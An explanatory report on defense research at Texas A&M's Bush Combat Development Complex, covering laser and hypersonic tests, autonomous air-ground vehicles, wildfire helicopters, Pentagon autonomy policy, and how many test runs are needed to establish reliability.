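Researchers can correct part of the distortion with adaptive optics. A sensor measures how the air has bent the light, and a mirror changes shape many times a second to cancel the effect. Williams wrote that the complex had made "notable strides" in this field, but gave no measurements. Researchers had begun directed energy work in the range before it officially opened. Tichenor said they eventually hoped to hit a hypersonic projectile in flight with a laser, though not in the first tests.

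### Raytheon's laser test

The best-documented laser test at the complex took place on September 21 and 22, 2023, before the BAM Range opened. The defense company Raytheon fired a 15-kilowatt laser weapon on the Innovation Proving Ground, the complex's outdoor range. The weapon tracked and destroyed multiple drones in flight, according to the Bush Combat Development Complex's *Raytheon and Texas A&M Establish Texas' First Laser Weapon Test Site* (2023).

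When Raytheon's representatives visited in February 2023, the complex expected them to ask about the BAM Range. Instead, they asked whether they could fire a laser weapon in the open air, which Texas had never allowed. James Creel, the engineer who led the project for the complex, said the question "did catch us off guard." A team from the complex and other state agencies worked out how to conduct the test safely and obtained a state permit.

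Raytheon had built the weapon in McKinney, Texas, and was due to ship it to Britain's Ministry of Defence the next month. It was the ninth the company had built there, and Raytheon had tested earlier ones in other states. The test therefore demonstrated an existing Raytheon product and the complex's ability to host live laser fire, not a result of the Army-funded research. The announcement omits the number of drones, their distance, the weather and any misses, so it is hard to judge how well the laser performed.

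### Designing hypersonic vehicles faster

A hypersonic vehicle compresses the air in front of it so strongly that the air becomes extremely hot. Engineers can estimate the temperature where the air comes to rest against the nose with a formula for an ideal gas:

temperature at the nose = outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × Mach number²)

The temperatures are in kelvins. If the outside air is at 220 kelvins (about −53°C), typical of high altitude, the formula gives about 1,050°C at Mach 5 and 4,350°C at Mach 10. Real air at Mach 10 is cooler because its molecules absorb some of the energy as they vibrate and break apart. These changes make the heating harder to calculate and can leave a layer of electrically charged gas, or plasma, around the vehicle, which interferes with radio signals.

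Designers cannot build and fly every shape they want to consider, so they compare most of them in computer simulations. The simulations are useful only if they predict heating and forces correctly. The Bush Combat Development Complex's *Hypersonics & Aerothermodynamics* describes combining simulations with experiments in wind tunnels and the BAM Range. Researchers can simulate a shape, test it and correct the model where the results differ. They can then use the improved model to rule out poor designs before paying for a flight test.

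A projectile on rails cannot turn or tumble freely, so rail tests are better suited to measuring heat and surface damage than stability and steering, which designers would still need to test in free flight. The announcements of the contract and the range's opening do not include a vehicle design or a comparison of simulated and measured heating, so they do not show how much time the approach saves.

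### Materials for heat and impact

The outer layer of a hypersonic vehicle must keep heat away from the interior, resist chemical attack by hot oxygen, wear away slowly or not at all, and stay strong enough to hold its shape. In a research call, the University Consortium for Applied Hypersonics (2022), a separate Pentagon program, asked for heat protection that could also generate power, carry sensors or reduce drag.

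Rain can also pit a vehicle's surface, and the damage from many impacts may change both the airflow and the heating. A raindrop two millimeters wide weighs about four milligrams, but a vehicle moving at Mach 10 hits it with about 25 joules of energy, as much as a one-kilogram weight has after falling 2.5 meters. That energy is concentrated on a spot a few millimeters across. Researchers could measure the pits directly by sending a sample through artificial rain and recovering it intact.

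The contract's materials research also matters for armor. A material may bend when pressed slowly but shatter when a projectile hits it, so slow laboratory tests can be a poor guide to how it behaves on impact. Researchers compare the two by strain rate, which is how quickly a material deforms in proportion to its size. A projectile that strikes a 10-centimeter block at 3.4 kilometers per second produces a strain rate of very roughly 34,000 per second, while an ordinary laboratory machine may pull a sample at 0.001 per second.

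Researchers study fast impacts by firing the gas gun at a sample and recording the collision with high-speed instruments. They can then examine the damage and compare it with a computer model's prediction. The Bush Combat Development Complex's *Ballistic, Aero-optics, and Materials Range* lists new armor and large defensive structures among the intended uses.

This part of the range was working by May 2025. Tichenor told Heckmann that the team had carried out several impact tests and had more scheduled "every couple of weeks." That was slower than the multiple tests a week the System had promised at the opening a month earlier, although a new facility may need time to reach full pace. Tichenor did not name the materials or give results.

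### The separate hypersonics consortium

TEES also manages a national research program on hypersonics, which is easy to confuse with the Army contract because their ceilings are similar. In October 2020 the Pentagon chose TEES to set up the University Consortium for Applied Hypersonics. The award was worth $20 million a year for up to five years, a maximum of $100 million, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Awards Applied Hypersonics Contract to Texas A&M University*. The sponsor is the Joint Hypersonics Transition Office, which is part of the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, not the Army.

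The money also serves a different purpose from the Army contract, under which TEES does research itself. Through the consortium, TEES helps the Pentagon connect universities across the country with companies and government laboratories so that academic research can be used in weapons. TEES had commitments from 41 institutions in at least 23 states when the program began. The first 18 research projects, worth $25.5 million in total, went to teams led by various universities, according to the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Department of Defense's Joint Hypersonics Transition Office announces inaugural University Consortium* (2021). Much of the $100 million ceiling therefore cannot be counted as money for research at Texas A&M.

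Texas A&M's own researchers can still win projects through the consortium. The Department of Defense's *DoD Awards Texas A&M University for Applied Hypersonics Research* announced one of them, a one-year, $500,000 study with Wichita State University and other partners. The study aimed to develop ways to quantify the weather that hypersonic vehicles meet at high altitude and near the edge of space. The subject overlaps with the BAM Range's work on rain and dust, but the transition office funded this study.

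The consortium probably continues under a new agreement. In March 2026 the Pentagon's research and engineering office signed a five-year "consortium" agreement with TEES, without competition, worth up to $16.9 million. HigherGov's record, *HQ0034269E024* (2026), does not mention hypersonics, but the original award's five years would have ended in late 2025, and the University Consortium for Applied Hypersonics' *Leadership* page still listed TEES and the transition office together in 2026. If the agreement continues the consortium, its ceiling has fallen from $20 million a year to an average of about $3.4 million a year. The new money may pay only for management, with research projects funded separately, or the program may have shrunk.

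## Testing autonomous vehicles and aircraft (2021 to 2026)

The other two research areas in the 2021 contract concern autonomous vehicles. One is coordinated maneuvering of air and ground vehicles, and the other is networks that keep working when parts of them fail. The complex also has an outdoor range where the Army and companies can test autonomous machines, most of them built by other organizations.

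### What aircraft and ground vehicles share

A drone can see past ridges and trees that block a ground vehicle's view. Texas A&M began a project to combine drones and ground vehicles under the 2019 agreement. Its researchers had already studied using sensors and computers outside a vehicle to collect and process data, then send the vehicle the results. Rough country has no such equipment, so drones would carry it in the new project, according to Texas A&M University's *Agile Technology Development (ATD)*. The vehicles also had to operate without cell towers or cloud computing, and sometimes without GPS.

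The researchers set out to answer four questions:

- What should a drone send, so that the message is small but still detailed enough to drive by?
- How can drones and ground vehicles plan their routes together so that they need to communicate as little as possible?
- How should the drones fly to keep their sensors pointed where the vehicles need them?
- How should a vehicle's software switch between the drones' information and its own sensors?

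The first question matters because radio capacity is limited. A map of a 40-meter square divided into 25-centimeter cells has 25,600 cells. At one byte per cell, it takes up about 26 kilobytes. An uncompressed two-megapixel color photograph takes up six megabytes, more than 200 times as much.

The team planned to build a fleet of drones and ground vehicles that could carry out a "movement to contact," in which a unit advances to find the enemy. The team would agree on performance measures with ARL and the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, test the fleet every year, and aim for a 25% improvement each time. The project's page does not include the measures or any yearly results. It lists the award as $65 million, which is the ceiling for the whole 2019 agreement rather than this project's budget.

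The Bush Combat Development Complex features nine research papers on coordinated maneuvering, all from 2020 or early 2021. They cover tasks that a team of vehicles would depend on, such as calibrating a camera with a LiDAR or planning a path over rough ground. One deals with autonomous grain carts. None of the titles mentions an aircraft working with a ground vehicle.

The research has since widened to include robots that jointly track several moving targets, drones that land on ground vehicles, and software that copes with broken hardware, according to the Bush Combat Development Complex's *Air–Ground Teamed Autonomy*. Texas A&M uses the Army Research Laboratory's software for drones under 20 pounds, according to the laboratory's slides. The work was still under way in June 2026, according to Texas A&M University.

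Two papers from 2026, neither with a known tie to Texas A&M, show the kind of results that such research can produce. Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, developed a way for a ground robot to decide when it needs a drone:

1. The robot generates 128 possible movements for the next four seconds and scores how likely they are to make progress without hitting anything.
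2. If the score stays too low for two seconds, the robot scores the same movements again, first as if the uncertain obstacles in their way were absent and then as if they were real.
3. If settling the question could raise the score enough, the robot asks the drone to look at that spot.
4. The robot adds the drone's information to its map and plans again.

The robot reached its goal in 98.9% of 180 simulated trials, and the drone flew 87.7% less than one that mapped continuously. The field experiments covered about two kilometers.

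In *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026), Mondal, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at ARL, describe software for a drone that recharges from a ground vehicle. The software changes the meeting point during the mission when wind or delays upset the plan. It reduced the rate at which the drone broke into its energy margin from 83% to 20%. The remaining 20% is as useful to a prospective user as the improvement. The complex's descriptions of its own air-ground research include no comparable figure.

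### What happens when a link fails

The Army wants robots to meet the enemy before its soldiers do, so the robots must stay in contact with the vehicles behind them. In an article from Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Lt. Col. Christopher Orlowski, the Army's product manager for robotic combat vehicles, called radio performance critical to that aim.

Texas A&M's network researchers try to keep information moving when a radio link or a node, such as a drone that relays messages, stops working. The Bush Combat Development Complex's *Resilient Real-Time Network Architectures* describes software that predicts the state of the network and rearranges it in real time. The researchers test it on small ground robots, drones and military-style radios.

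Texas A&M Engineering (2022) described a demonstration in which several cameras tracked a moving vehicle, but the network transmitted video from only one at a time to save capacity. Machine-learning software chose and switched cameras without human help. The researchers had divided the job into small programs, called microservices, that can run on different computers. If one computer fails, the network can move its program to another and route the data there.

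The announcement does not name a funder or give the length of any interruption during a switch. During a one-second interruption, a vehicle moving at 10 meters per second (22 miles per hour) travels 10 meters and has to rely on its own sensors or stop. The air-ground project's fourth question is therefore also a question about networks.

Another Texas A&M team built a robot that detects radio interference and switches to a clearer channel or another medium, such as infrared light, according to Texas A&M Engineering. The project has no known link to the Army contract.

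### DARES and the amphibious robots

In July 2021, two months before the Army signed the larger contract, TEES announced a separate project with ARL called Distributed Autonomous Robotic Experiments and Simulations (DARES). Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M Engineering Awarded 5-Year, Up To $24 Million Army Research Contract* describes the award as "proposed," so it may not yet have been final, and the $24 million was a maximum. The announcement calls the award both a contract and a cooperative agreement.

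Srikanth Saripalli, who had worked on RELLIS-3D, led a team of 20 faculty members. They planned to build virtual proving grounds, which are simulated sites for developing and testing driving software, and to collect and label data from cameras, thermal cameras, LiDAR and radar in real and simulated surroundings. RELLIS-3D had no thermal or radar data, which can help when darkness, dust or smoke hides an obstacle from an ordinary camera.

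DARES would also link RELLIS to ARL's Robotics Research Collaboration Campus in Maryland. The laboratory uses about 200 acres there for robotics, on a peninsula where the Army once tested munitions, according to the U.S. Army. The laboratory's *Robotics Research Collaboration Campus (R2C2)* (2023) describes a "Distributed Virtual Proving Ground" that connects sites across the country. Such a network could allow real robots in Texas and Maryland to take part in the same exercise as simulated ones.

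The Texas laboratory involved also proposed merging virtual scenes with live data from moving vehicles at a single site, according to Texas A&M University's *Team Collaborations*, which expands the name DARES differently. A robot crossing an empty field could then react to a simulated truck, and a mistake would not cause a collision.

These accounts describe intentions. It is unclear how much the Army eventually paid, whether the team released the sensor data, or how often the two sites ran experiments together.

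ARL gave the university another, smaller award in September 2025 for "robotic mobility and defense in amphibious environments." It is worth up to $2.79 million over two years, and the Army obligated about $2.58 million of that at the start, according to HigherGov's *W911NF25CA029* (2025). TEES was the only bidder. The record includes no description of the robots, but shorelines are difficult for them because wheels lose grip in wet sand and water blocks most radio signals.

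### What the Innovation Proving Ground can measure

In 2021 the Bush Combat Development Complex expected its outdoor range, the Innovation Proving Ground (IPG), to be fully operational by fall 2022. The complex announced the range's "first customer" twice, in April 2021 and March 2023. On the second occasion, cadets and Texas National Guard soldiers joined the Army's robotic combat vehicle office to work with vehicles under development, according to Seiber's *Bush Combat Development Complex Innovation Proving Ground Supports First Customer*.

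Bush Combat Development Complex's *Innovation Proving Grounds* lists these test areas:

- a one-mile track with different surfaces, slopes and obstacles;
- an off-road area with trails, lanes of adjustable soil and a place to drive through water;
- eight buildings that testers can rearrange to imitate a town;
- tunnels that testers can flood, with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals as thick earth would;
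- a 10-mile air corridor for drones flying out of their operators' sight.

In 2022, the Army expected the range to cover 200 acres, but an older version of the Bush Combat Development Complex page gives 134 and a 2024 announcement gives roughly 150. Both versions of the page put the range's cost at $50 million, although the Legislature's $50 million was also for the BAM Range.

Cameras and sensors cover the test areas full time, and a private 5G network sends their data to analysts during the test. The Bush Combat Development Complex's *Air, Ground, & Cyber* divides the data into three types: network, vehicle and mission performance. The data could include how long a message took to arrive, how a vehicle moved, and whether it finished its task. Testers can also attack the network or a vehicle's software and watch what happens.

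Sensors outside the vehicle are especially valuable because a robot's own log records the position its software calculated, which may be wrong. An outside camera can show the robot's actual position, so testers can find errors the software missed. The complex does not state how accurately it tracks vehicles, which would determine how small an error testers could find.

### The summit and the xTech contest

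Army Futures Command hosted a Human-Machine Integration Summit at Texas A&M on November 6 and 7, 2024. "Human-machine integration" is the Army's term for units that combine soldiers and robots. The Bush Combat Development Complex helped plan the event, and hundreds of people attended. According to the complex's *Aggieland Supports Army Human-Machine Integration Summit*, they saw more than a dozen vehicles and other systems on display or in demonstrations.

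The complex called the summit the first of what might become an annual event, but the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* called it the fourth, so it was probably the first only at Texas A&M. The Army's stated purpose was to tell companies and universities what it needed and to look for ways to cut costs. The complex's account does not mention any measurements or who paid.

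The xTech Overwatch contest, held at the complex from October 27 to 29, 2025, was closer to a test because the Army evaluated the entries in mock missions alongside armored platoons. The Army's xTech program, which awards prizes to companies with promising technology, selected 40 firms from 640 applications, and 37 competed. They brought drones, ground robots, radio equipment and planning software. Twenty firms won $20,000 each and a chance at up to $2 million in prototype funding, the Bush Combat Development Complex (2025) reported. The winners were also due to join a First Cavalry Division exercise in 2026.

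Soldiers gave the companies feedback during the contest, which can expose problems such as awkward controls. The announcement does not report scores, the number of runs per machine or any failures. More than half of the competitors won, so winning shows that the Army wanted to see more of a product but does not establish that the product was reliable.

### The wildfire helicopters

The largest publicly announced autonomy program at the Bush Combat Development Complex aims to develop Black Hawk helicopters that can fight wildfires without a pilot. The Texas Legislature appropriated $59.8 million to the program for fiscal 2026 and 2027, according to the complex's *Texas A&M System to Lead $59.8M Autonomous Helicopter Wildfire Response Initiative*. The money covers facilities, equipment and up to four helicopters, InnovationMap reported.

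The complex runs the program, ALIAS Texas, with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It builds on a DARPA program that used MATRIX, an automation system from the helicopter maker Sikorsky. MATRIX first flew a Black Hawk with nobody aboard in February 2022, in Kentucky. DARPA says Sikorsky also demonstrated autonomous fire suppression in California and Connecticut.

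The Texas team is adding capabilities that fire crews need. It wants the helicopter to drop water, carry cargo on a sling, move firefighters, evacuate the injured and map the fire. Smoke, sudden winds and other nearby aircraft make all of these tasks harder.

By July 2026 the program had tested early versions of its firefighting software with the Austin Fire Department and the Texas Military Department. It had also joined a search-and-rescue exercise in May. Larkin reported in *ALIAS Texas, a year in review* that six more tests were planned for the year, mostly of software, ending with a trial of a basic working version at RELLIS. The team expects its first helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot in June 2028. Larkin gives no performance figures, such as how accurately the software predicted a fire's spread.

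Texas A&M University's *Advancing AI for National Impact* describes the university as lead partner on a "$59.8M DARPA ALIAS program" that has demonstrated pilotless military helicopters. But the $59.8 million is state of Texas funding for work that had not yet received its first such helicopter, and the flights took place elsewhere under DARPA and Sikorsky.

The Army has supplied Black Hawks to the program and has its own interest in the work, because dust and battlefield smoke blind pilots much as wildfire smoke does. It is also developing an autonomy kit for its whole Black Hawk fleet, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

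### What Pentagon policy requires

A successful demonstration shows that a machine can do something, while assurance is evidence and argument that it will behave acceptably under stated conditions, including outside a prepared test course.

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires developers to verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software, checking that they meet the specification and suit their intended use. The weapon must then go through realistic developmental and operational tests, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behavior. If the system later changes, for example because its software has learned from new data, they must test it again to make sure its safety features still work.

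Senior officials must also review most fully autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. Some defensive weapons under human supervision are exempt. The directive does not set a maximum failure rate, so each program has to decide how reliable its weapon must be.

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover the firefighting helicopters or most of the research robots. It would matter for a product such as the automated anti-drone weapon that Allen Control Systems, one of the xTech winners, brought to Bryan, and a contest at this stage does not replace the required tests.

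### How many runs are enough

Suppose a robot has a fixed chance *p* of failing on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it completes *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean runs to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a failure rate of 1%, 0.99²⁹⁸ is slightly above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is slightly below it, so testers need 299 runs without a failure. If they decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need more runs.

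| Failure rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At ten minutes a run, 299 runs take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500, or 62 eight-hour days. A three-day contest among 37 firms is too short to give each firm that much testing. The formula also shows the uncertainty in good results. Samineni and colleagues reported a 98.9% success rate, or two failures in 180 simulated trials. At the same level of confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3.5%.

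In practice, test runs are rarely independent. A robot that drives the same trail 299 times in the same weather has mostly shown that it can handle that trail in that weather. The bicycle robot in Zurich later had trouble with new leaves, which no number of runs in early April would have revealed.

### Why simulation needs field data

In simulation, researchers can run thousands of tests overnight, change one condition at a time and include events too dangerous to stage, such as a person stepping in front of a vehicle. The complex has been building a digital model of the whole IPG, partly to repeat high-risk events.

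However, an error in the simulator affects every run. If the simulated mud is too firm, a robot may cross it 2,995 times without getting stuck and still get stuck on its first attempt in real mud. The simulated runs would show only that the failure rate is below 0.1% in the simulator.

Field tests can expose such an error quickly. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, two or more failures in 50 real runs would happen only about once in 840 such tests, so they would be strong evidence against the simulation. But 50 runs without a failure would not confirm the simulation, since they rule out only failure rates above about 5.8%. Researchers therefore also need to compare simulated and real values of quantities they can measure on every run, such as stopping distance, wheel slip or the range at which a sensor detects a log. They could do this at one site with the IPG's instruments and digital model.

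### What the complex has made public

The complex is not known to have published a test standard, safety case or failure data for an autonomous system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. None of the complex's press-release headlines from July 2018 to July 2026 announces any of the three. The Army or the companies may hold such records privately, since the military often restricts test results and firms have little reason to publish their failures.

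The Army has chosen another organization, the research group Battelle, to develop at least one assurance tool. In January 2026 it awarded about $6.3 million for a project called Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense (GUARD), according to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI's 'unpredictable behaviors' and safeguard autonomous systems*. Advanced Technology International manages the agreement. The software would map how an AI system's inputs lead to actions and events, so that analysts can look for unexpected behavior before, during and after field tests. It would also produce a risk profile for each system. The Army will pay the full amount only if the project completes every milestone, and the software may account for only part of that amount because the award notice also mentions launchers and warheads.
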